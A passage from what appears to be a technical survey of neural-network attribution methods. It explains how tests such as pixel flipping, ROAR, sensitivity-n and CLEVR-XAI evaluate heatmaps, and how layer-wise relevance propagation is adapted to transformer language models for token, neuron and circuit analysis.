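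Results also vary with the task. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both did well on the randomization test, unlike in the earlier findings for images. The study repeated the test with five sets of random weights and found similar results for a hurricane forecast and for 100 other predictions. A method's results on photographs therefore don't reliably predict its results on other data.

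## How well do the methods find the inputs that matter?

A heatmap that depends on every learned weight passes a randomization test but can still mark the wrong pixels. Researchers test the scores more directly by removing the inputs that a method ranks highest and measuring how far the output falls, or by constructing a task in which they know where the evidence is.

### Pixel flipping on photographs

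Pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced on digits, changes the highest-scoring inputs first and records how quickly the output falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs by replacing regions of 9 × 9 pixels with random values. They summarized the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averaged over all images:

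AOPC = [(f(x) − f(x_0)) + (f(x) − f(x_1)) + … + (f(x) − f(x_L))] / (L + 1)

Here x_k is the image after k replacements, so x_0 is the original. A larger AOPC means that the output falls sooner or further.

In the example network at (3, 1), we remove an input by setting it to zero. Removing x1 first takes the output from 2 to 0, where it stays, so the AOPC is (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.33. Removing x2 first takes the output from 2 to 5 and then to 0, so the AOPC is (0 − 3 + 2)/3 = −0.33. AOPC depends only on the order of removal, so gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and the z-plus rule all get 1.33, although their scores differ. The saliency map gets −0.33 because it drops the sign and puts x2 first. It correctly measures the output's sensitivity to each input, which is different from the drop in output that AOPC measures.

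Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets: ImageNet and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. They replaced the 100 highest-ranked regions, which cover 15.7 per cent of an image. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by the deconvnet and then saliency maps. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. Several of these researchers had developed LRP, but they kept the settings from the 2015 paper rather than tuning them for the test.

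Saliency maps did worse than a random order on SUN397 but better than random on MIT Places, at least for the first regions. Both tests used the same classifier, which was trained on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients are less meaningful on photographs unlike those it was trained on.

They also compared the heatmaps' file sizes, reasoning that a good heatmap should be simple. Saved as PNG files, LRP heatmaps averaged 154 to 155 kilobytes, deconvnet heatmaps 164 to 167, and saliency maps 177 to 183. This confirms that LRP heatmaps are less noisy, but not that they find the inputs that matter, since a blank heatmap would have an even smaller file.

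The ranking of the methods can also change with the number of pixels removed. Ancona and colleagues explained a network's score for a handwritten 0 with two methods: removing one pixel at a time, and Integrated Gradients. When they then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them, the first method's order changed the output faster at the start, because it put the pixels with the greatest individual effect first. After about 20 pixels, the order from Integrated Gradients had the greater effect. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty centre of the 0, where single pixels may matter little but many together matter a lot.

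LRP and guided backpropagation also did better than gradients in later tests with blurred patches. Zheng and colleagues attribute such results to the heatmaps' alignment with the image. Deleting the parts of the image that the network processes would lower the predicted class's score even if the heatmap looked the same for every class, so a method can do well in pixel flipping and still fail the class comparisons.

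### Images unlike the training data

A network usually hasn't been trained on photographs with random or grey patches, so its output may fall because the picture is unlike the training data, not because the patches covered important evidence.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

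They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and ranked those four last, the worst possible order. Removing features in that order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75 per cent of the features were gone and the informative ones were being removed.

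This example supports retraining only if "important" means informative about the label. All 16 features contain a shared disturbance, so the original model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it, as in the distractor example of Kindermans and colleagues. Removing them then harms the original model because it relies on them. Retraining hides this reliance because the new model learns to predict without them.

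### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues call their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means that the method found more of the information.

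The baselines are a random choice of pixels and an edge detector, neither of which uses the model. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90 per cent of the pixels for Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes).

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
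| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest left accuracy almost unchanged. Gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients also did worse than random, and the same was true on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, but in their figures for 10 per cent removal, guided backpropagation lowered accuracy slightly more than random removal did on all three datasets.

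Part of the failure comes from ranking negative scores last, which treats a pixel that strongly lowers the output as one of the least important. Squaring the scores before ranking them brought the three basic methods slightly above random.

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance,

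SmoothGrad-Squared = SmoothGrad² + VarGrad

In the example network with σ = 1, this gives 0.92² + 0.36 = 1.21 for x1 and 2.76² + 0.36, or about 8.0, for x2. On real photographs the average gradient is often close to zero, so the variance makes up most of the sum and the two methods give similar rankings. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these rankings do so well, but they noticed that both methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels.

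### Objections to retraining

Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so a new network may be able to fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. ROAR would then favour blurry heatmaps whatever they show about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested this by processing finished heatmaps without using the model or the data. Such processing can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR result. Blurrier heatmaps did better on three image datasets and also in ROAD, a variant of ROAR.

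*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Smoothing the heatmaps from its own method raised their result to the level of Grad-CAM's. For Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

ROAR also measures retrained networks rather than the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats it more as a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and the model uses only x1. A faithful attribution gives x1 all the credit. But if x1 is removed, a retrained model can use x2 and be just as accurate, so the correct attribution looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and test several levels of removal, so that a sudden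 drop in accuracy can reveal when the last redundant copy is gone.

The test also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels, with three training runs each. The comparison used CIFAR-10 because 120 runs were too many to repeat on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues had the resources to use ImageNet, but they did not test LRP, and they warn against applying their results to methods they left out.

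### Sensitivity-n

Pixel flipping and ROAR use only the order of the scores. Sensitivity-n also uses their values, since it requires the scores in every set of n features to sum to the effect of removing that set. As Ancona and colleagues proved, none of their methods can satisfy it for every n unless the model behaves linearly. The example network shows how three of them fail:

| Inputs set to zero | Drop in output | Removal scores, summed | Gradient times input, summed | Integrated Gradients, summed |
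|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| x2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −2.5 |
| Both | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Removal scores are correct for single features by definition, and Integrated Gradients is correct for the full set because it satisfies completeness, but neither is correct in all three rows.

Since no method can be perfect, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. They removed 100 random sets of n features from each of about 1,000 inputs per dataset, and calculated the correlation between the sum of the removed features' scores and the drop in output. They varied n from one feature to about 80 per cent of them, and repeated the test on digits, photographs and film reviews.

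One-at-a-time removal had a perfect correlation when a single input was removed (n = 1), but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, and the epsilon rule with suitable activation functions did better for large sets of inputs. DeepLIFT loses completeness in a recurrent network whose neurons multiply each other's values, and its results there diverged from those of Integrated Gradients. On Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

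Doubling every score would make the sums wrong but would not change the correlation, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The test also sets features to zero without retraining the model, so it has the same problem as pixel flipping: the model is given unfamiliar inputs.

### Scenes with a known answer

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested explanations on computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface, without altering the images or the model. The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What colour is the small metal cube?" Only one object matters for a simple question, so an explanation should mark that object.

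They measured mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's relevance that falls inside the object's outline. For rank accuracy, they took as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the outline contains and calculated the share that lay inside it. The network answered 98.2 per cent of the 39,761 simple questions correctly, and the table gives averages for these correct answers.

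| Method | Target object, mass | Target object, rank | All objects, mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
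| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

These are best-case results, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by their accuracy on the same simple questions. Someone explaining an ordinary model can't do this, because they have no outlines to check the results against. The settings mattered a great deal. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 with a grey baseline but only 0.27 with the usual black one. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its developers recommend. LRP did best with the z-plus rule in every hidden layer and the z-B rule at the input, and very poorly with the epsilon rule throughout.

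For objects of more than 1,000 pixels, the gradient's mass accuracy rose to 0.82, not far below LRP's 0.91. LRP still scored highest on complex questions that involve several objects. With the settings unchanged and the strictest choice of relevant objects, it reached 0.82, compared with 0.67 for Integrated Gradients and 0.65 for guided backpropagation.

These results conflict with earlier tests. Guided backpropagation had failed the randomization tests and done worse than random in ROAR, and Sixt and colleagues had shown that the z-plus rule loses information about the class. Arras and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests were misleading because they altered the model or the data. They also suggest that losing class information may matter mainly in networks deeper than their 12-layer one.

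Another explanation is that the tests change different things. The class comparison by Sixt and colleagues changes only which output class is explained. In CLEVR-XAI, the question enters the network and changes the activations. A method that follows strong activations back to the image can then find the right object without explaining why the network preferred "red" to "blue". Guided backpropagation fits this account because its heatmaps barely depend on the class, yet about four fifths of the relevance it put on objects fell on the target.

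The outlines are also imperfect because they leave out shadows, which the network could use to recognize shapes. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself, and the results hardly changed. The plain background also makes the task easier than it would be with most photographs. The 2026 benchmark in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* avoids this weakness by using busy backgrounds.

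### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that users can't rely on some attribution methods to learn, for example, whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output depends on the feature at all.

Three functions of a single input show why:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 1.5)

h(x) = x + 2·ReLU(1 − x)

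The functions f, g and h all output 3 at x = 3. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires a score of 3 for f, 3 for g and 1 for h. f and g therefore get the same score, even though f is increasing at x = 3 and g is decreasing. The scores for f and h differ, although the two functions are identical for every x above 1. This is because the score depends on the function's value at the baseline, which may be far from the input being explained.

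The main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Suppose someone uses such a method's scores to decide which of two kinds of behaviour a model shows near the input. In the worst case, the rates of correct decisions for the two kinds sum to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip. The proof requires a baseline that can lie outside this neighbourhood of the input and a class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

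Of the commonly used methods, the theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values relative to a set of baseline examples. Its version of Integrated Gradients can average over many baselines, so the theorem also covers Expected Gradients. It does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does reveal whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

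The theorem does not directly cover DeepLIFT or LRP, because it applies to attributions that depend only on the function a model computes. DeepLIFT and many LRP rules can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. That doesn't make them reliable. DeepLIFT is complete in the one-input examples, so it gives f and g the same score of 3. The basic LRP rule equals gradient times input and gives scores of 3 and −3, which distinguish f from g, but only for changes too small to reach a bend in the function.

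A worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tried to predict from the scores whether to raise or lower a feature, and whether changing it by up to 10 per cent of its range would matter. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was much better than guessing on images. The image features were single pixels, so the result is little evidence about whether a heatmap marks the right region.

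Their alternative is to test the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can change by no more than the feature does, and we want to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can raise the output by 0.01. If it can, their formula gives five random trials a chance of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent, of detecting it. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features changing together, so ten features require about 20,000 trials for a chance above 90 per cent.

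*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. To address this, it scores groups of features instead of individual ones.

### Finding faults in a model

Heatmaps have exposed real faults in classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier trained on Pascal VOC photographs. In many pictures of horses, the relevance fell on a source tag, a line of text in the corner, rather than the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The classifier no longer recognized the horse when the tag was removed, and it classified a picture of a car as a horse when the tag was pasted onto it.

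The heatmaps suggested the fault, and the edited pictures confirmed it. The case also suited heatmaps because the tag was visible, separate from the horse, and obvious in meaning once noticed.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted misleading cues in training images and checked that the resulting networks relied on them. The explanations did little to help people who did not know which cue to look for, especially when the cue was something like a slightly blurred background. A heatmap can mark the background, but it can't show that the blur mattered. Some attributions also pointed to a cue that the network did not use. People who already suspect a particular cue can test for it more directly by removing it and running the model again.

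## How does relevance propagation work in language models?

Most language models are transformers, which predict one token at a time. The output to explain is usually the logit of the next token. Each prompt token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. The original LRP rules cover weighted sums and activation functions, but a transformer also multiplies activations by each other and divides them by their own size. Gradient times input, the usual starting point for LRP rules, does not work for either operation.

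### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds its results to this list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

In the attention part of a layer, the model computes a query for the token it is updating, and a key and a value for each token that can contribute. The dot product of the query with a key gives a matching score, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights p that sum to 1. The output is a weighted average of the values:

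y = p_1·v_1 + p_2·v_2 + …

The weights of an ordinary layer stay fixed after training, but attention weights change with every input.

Normalization layers keep the numbers in a steady range. RMSNorm divides them by their root mean square. LayerNorm subtracts their mean and then divides by their standard deviation.

In most recent models, the feed-forward part (also called the MLP) is gated, which means each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through an activation function such as SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other.

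### Why gradient times input breaks

For the product f = a·b with a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2), so gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6. The scores sum to 12, twice the output. This follows from Euler's identity for homogeneous functions, since doubling both factors quadruples the product.

The error compounds with depth. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) shows that when the activation function is treated as linear, a path's attribution doubles at each gated layer. The attribution of a path through all 32 gated layers of Llama 3.1 8B would be inflated by a factor of 2³², or more than four billion.

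Normalization has the opposite effect. For the inputs (1, 7), the root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm returns 0.2 and 1.4. The gradient of the second output is (−0.028, 0.004), and multiplying it by the inputs gives scores of −0.028 and 0.028. The scores sum to zero although the output is 1.4, because doubling both inputs would leave the output unchanged.

Real normalization layers add a small constant ε to the variance, so a little relevance survives. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that the surviving share in LayerNorm is ε / (ε + variance), which is about 0.001 per cent when ε = 0.00001 and the variance is 1. Inside the network, the residual stream carries some relevance around the normalization layers. But many models normalize once more just before computing the logits, and no residual connection bypasses that layer.

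Attention combines a product with a softmax. Suppose the query is 1 and two tokens have values of 1 and −1, which are also their keys. The matching scores are then 1 and −1, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.76. Gradient times input gives 1.09 and 0.09 to the two tokens and 0.42 to the query. These total 1.60, which is 0.84 more than the output. Ali and colleagues show that this excess is twice the covariance between the matching scores and the tokens, and the covariance here is 0.42.

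### Holding weights and normalizers constant

They fix this by treating the attention weights and the normalizer as constants in the backward pass. Both layers then behave like linear layers, so gradient times input conserves relevance through them. In the RMSNorm example, the divisor is fixed at 5, so the second output is 7/5 and the second input receives the full 1.4. In the attention example, the tokens receive 0.88 and −0.12, which sum to 0.76. In PyTorch, this takes one `detach` call in each attention head and each normalization layer.

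Ali and colleagues tested the repair on text classifiers and on transformers for graphs. For text, they replaced every token with a placeholder, restored the tokens in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. The table gives results for two sets of film reviews.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
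| Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers | 0.713 | 0.738 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Normalizers constant | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from holding the normalizers constant. Holding only the attention weights constant made the result slightly worse on IMDB. The repaired method is also faster than gradient times input because its backward pass has less to compute. On SST-2 it took 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for gradient times input and 0.024 for the prediction itself.

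In one application, they explained the difference between the positive and negative logits of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but "lee" and "barry" pushed the result towards positive and "castro" and "saddam hussein" towards negative. They did not check this by swapping names in test sentences, because the altered sentences may be unlike the training data.

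Arras and colleagues note that early LRP code for transformers applied the rules in the attention blocks but not to the activation functions of the MLP blocks.

### Splitting products and expanding the softmax

Constant attention weights leave the query with no relevance, even though the query helps to determine which tokens contribute. In the attention example, setting the query to zero would make the weights equal and reduce the output from 0.76 to 0. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore pass relevance through the attention weights as well, in three steps:

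1. Divide the output's relevance among the terms p_i·v_i in proportion to their size and sign, and give half of each term's share to the weight and half to the value.
2. Pass the weights' relevance through the softmax by approximating it as a linear function at the actual input: R(q_i) = q_i · (R(p_i) − p_i · sum of R(p_j) over all tokens j), where q_i is a matching score.
3. Divide the relevance of each matching score equally between the query and the key.

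In the example, step 1 assigns relevance of 0.44 and −0.06 to the values and the same amounts to the weights. Step 2 passes 0.105 to each matching score, and step 3 splits each score's 0.105 between the query and a token.

The weights had a total relevance of 0.38, but only 0.21 passed through the softmax. The approximation's constant term absorbs the other 0.17, as a bias would. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss because a softmax with N inputs returns 1/N for each when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. Earlier methods forced the scores to account for all the relevance, and most of them could become numerically unstable.

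The table compares the results with the effect of setting each quantity to zero.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query | Absorbed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Removal | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.76 | | 1.82 |

Both repairs restore the correct total, but the scores from gradient times input are closest to the effects of removal. Conservation therefore doesn't make the individual scores better in a single layer. It mainly helps by stopping errors from multiplying across many layers.

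Splitting products equally also makes the scores depend on how the code groups the factors. For a·b·c, computing a·b first gives half of the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b, while computing b·c first gives half to a. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method that makes the shares adjustable and borrows AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method found important input tokens better than gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did, but that comparison included no version of LRP.

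Achtibat and colleagues use the epsilon rule for linear layers in language models, where they saw little noise, and the gamma rule in vision transformers, where noise was a problem. They report that their explanations were more faithful than those from competing methods on LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and required about as much computation as one backward pass.

They also scored individual neurons and then changed them. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", the model answered "Arctic", and a relevant neuron responded to text about cold. Switching it off and activating a neuron for dry climates changed the answer to "Desert". Activating a neuron for sweets instead produced "Candy Store". The example shows that the chosen neurons affected the output, but one prompt is little evidence of how often this works.

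### Relevance for positions

Attention weights computed only from the content of tokens would ignore word order, so transformers also encode each token's position. Some add a position vector to each embedding. Many recent models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers gave positional encodings no relevance. They instead treat each input as a token paired with its position. For example, if an embedding entry of 3 and a position entry of 1 add up to 4, and this sum has a relevance of 4, the embedding receives 3 and the position receives 1. A method that reports only the token's share leaves out a quarter of the relevance.

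For rotary encoding, the position receives half of the rotated query's relevance and half of the rotated key's. This happens in every layer, so the position's relevance is collected separately for each layer and added to the token's score at the end.

They compared their method with AttnLRP on fine-tuned text classifiers, LLaMA 3 and a vision transformer, and report significantly better results in tests that remove inputs and in locating objects. In some cases, the relevance of the positions alone did better than existing methods. The method still takes about as much computation as one backward pass. The rules conserve relevance, but the final step adds up only positive contributions, so the published scores no longer sum to the output and can't show evidence against it.

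### Rules for operations instead of layers

New architectures keep introducing layers that have no LRP rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of rules for whole layers. It applies them to the computation graph, the record of operations that PyTorch keeps for backpropagation.

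The graph does not always store the values LRP requires. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch does not need to keep a and b to compute the gradient. But LRP uses their values to divide the relevance of c between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then completes the division and carries the result down to the point it had reached, without a second pass through the graph.

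Lee and Millan Arias illustrate the addition problem with a simple rule that splits relevance according to absolute size. As the counterexample from Bach and colleagues showed, this rule can hide evidence against the output. A general implementation therefore still depends on choosing good rules.

The 47 rules covered 99.92 per cent of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 architectures, including the speech model Whisper and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. This means the method can run on these models, but it doesn't establish that the explanations are right. On the image network VGG-16, the method scored 1.77 in a test based on pixel flipping, compared with 1.69 for a specialized implementation, and the two were equivalent on a vision transformer. For question answering, its top-ranked token was correct in 93.70 per cent of cases with RoBERTa-large and 95.06 per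 cent with Flan-T5-large. The computing resources it needs grow at the same rate as those for backpropagation. Lee and Millan Arias describe it as practical on consumer hardware for models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, though many current language models are much larger.

### From tokens to components

LRP gives every hidden neuron a relevance score as it works back to the input, so it can also show which parts of a model contributed to a prediction. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to rank the attention heads of a transformer, stopping the backward pass at the layer of interest instead of continuing to the input tokens.

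Scores for components are easier to check than scores for tokens, because researchers can change a component and measure the result. In activation patching, they run the model on two slightly different prompts, then repeat the first run with one component's activation copied from the second. The change in the output is the component's effect. This requires a separate run for every component.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass:

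estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on the original prompt) · gradient

Apart from the sign, attribution patching is gradient times input with the other prompt as the baseline, so it has the same problems. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient, a component's relevance divided by its activation. It holds normalizers constant, uses LRP's output-to-input ratio for activation functions, and halves the gradient at gated layers.

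The RmsNorm example shows why this can help. Suppose a swap changes the second input from 7 to −7. The second output falls from 1.4 to −1.4, a change of −2.8. The gradient predicts −14·0.004 = −0.056, while the LRP coefficient of 0.2 predicts −14·0.2 = −2.8. The LRP estimate is exact because the swap leaves the normalizer at 5. If the swap changes the 7 to 1 instead, the normalizer falls to 1 and the true change is −0.4. The gradient estimate of −0.024 and the LRP estimate of −1.2 are then both inaccurate.

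Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real swaps on 100 pairs of prompts. A typical prompt is "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The other prompt in the pair swaps the names. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual effects.

| Component | Estimate | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | Qwen2-7B |
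|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Gradient | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.740 | 0.230 |
| Residual stream | RelP | 0.968 | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.549 |
| Attention | Gradient | 0.979 | 0.961 | 0.461 | 0.395 |
| Attention | RelP | 0.962 | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.569 |
| MLP | Gradient | 0.195 | 0.551 | 0.006 | 0.471 |
| MLP | RelP | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.956 | 0.622 |

The improvement was largest for the MLP outputs. In GPT-2 large, the gradient's estimates had almost no relation to the real effects, while RelP's matched them closely. RelP did worse than the gradient only for attention in GPT-2 small, and the difference was slight. The experiments used no special rule for attention, so they are stronger evidence for the treatment of normalization and activation functions than for AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax.

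Agreement was much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested. All these results come from one simple task, and the correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size. These results are still some of the most direct evidence for LRP, because the estimates were compared with effects measured inside the same model.

### Circuits of neurons

A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues, who developed RelP independently at about the same time, used it to find circuits of MLP neurons. Researchers had often assumed that single neurons were too hard to interpret, and had trained sparse autoencoders. These are extra networks that rewrite activations as a longer list of feature values, most of them zero.

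Earlier evidence seemed to support that assumption. In the small model Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations inside the MLP instead of its output made circuits about 100 times smaller.

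They used 300 pairs of inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", to select neurons, then tested those neurons on 40 other pairs. When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average activations, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb. Setting only the selected neurons to their average activations removed almost all of that preference. RelP needed fewer neurons than Integrated Gradients and used one backward pass instead of ten.

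They then traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP picked out 257 neurons for this question. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, produced the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions tested, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

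These interventions confirm that the neurons matter, but the test of the groups was lenient because the researchers chose the neurons partly by their descriptions and could choose a different strength for each group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026) extends this work by searching for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

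### Neurons for languages and tasks

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used AttnLRP to look for neurons that LLaMA2-7B needs for a particular language. They computed each neuron's relevance on many texts and selected neurons whose relevance in one language was concentrated in a few extreme values. Then they set the selected neurons to zero and tested the model in three languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with random sets of neurons of the same size for comparison.

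| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, same number | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Selected for Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, same number | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Removing the neurons selected for Vietnamese clearly harmed Vietnamese most, although it also harmed English and Chinese. The neurons selected for Chinese failed the test, because removing them harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese, and harmed Chinese less than removing random neurons did. Le and Li nevertheless write that their method beat random selection across all languages. Removing the neurons selected for English lowered both the English and Vietnamese results by about 24 per cent. The experiment tests the relevance scores and the method of selecting neurons together, so the failure may lie in the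 selection method rather than the scores.

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) used LRP to choose neurons for steering, or changing activations to make a model perform a task. They estimated each neuron's effect with an LRP-modified gradient and checked some of the highest-ranked neurons on English-to-French translation with Llama 3.2 3B. Some of the 16 neurons with the largest expected benefit still made the correct answer less likely. The best steering strength for one neuron also depended on the strength used for others.

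They therefore use the LRP ranking only as a starting point and repeatedly adjust which neurons to change and by how much. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing 1 to 64 neurons was usually enough to make the model perform the task, and often worked as well as putting ten examples in the prompt. These results reflect the whole procedure rather than the LRP ranking alone, since the adjustment corrects errors in the initial scores.

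### Reducing hallucinations

Models that accept images sometimes describe objects that aren't there. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses AttnLRP to measure how much each answer depends on the image and how much on the text. The image tended to have less relevance when the answer was wrong. Before each new token, the method adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers to try to increase the image's relevance, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. It discards the adjustments after each token and never changes the model's weights.

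On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent, compared with 87.0 for the best competing method. In a captioning test, the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 52 to 42.7 per cent. The captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, 72 per cent instead of 75.2, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious descriptions. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions with invented objects fell from 25.6 to 21.2 per cent, while the share of real objects mentioned rose slightly.

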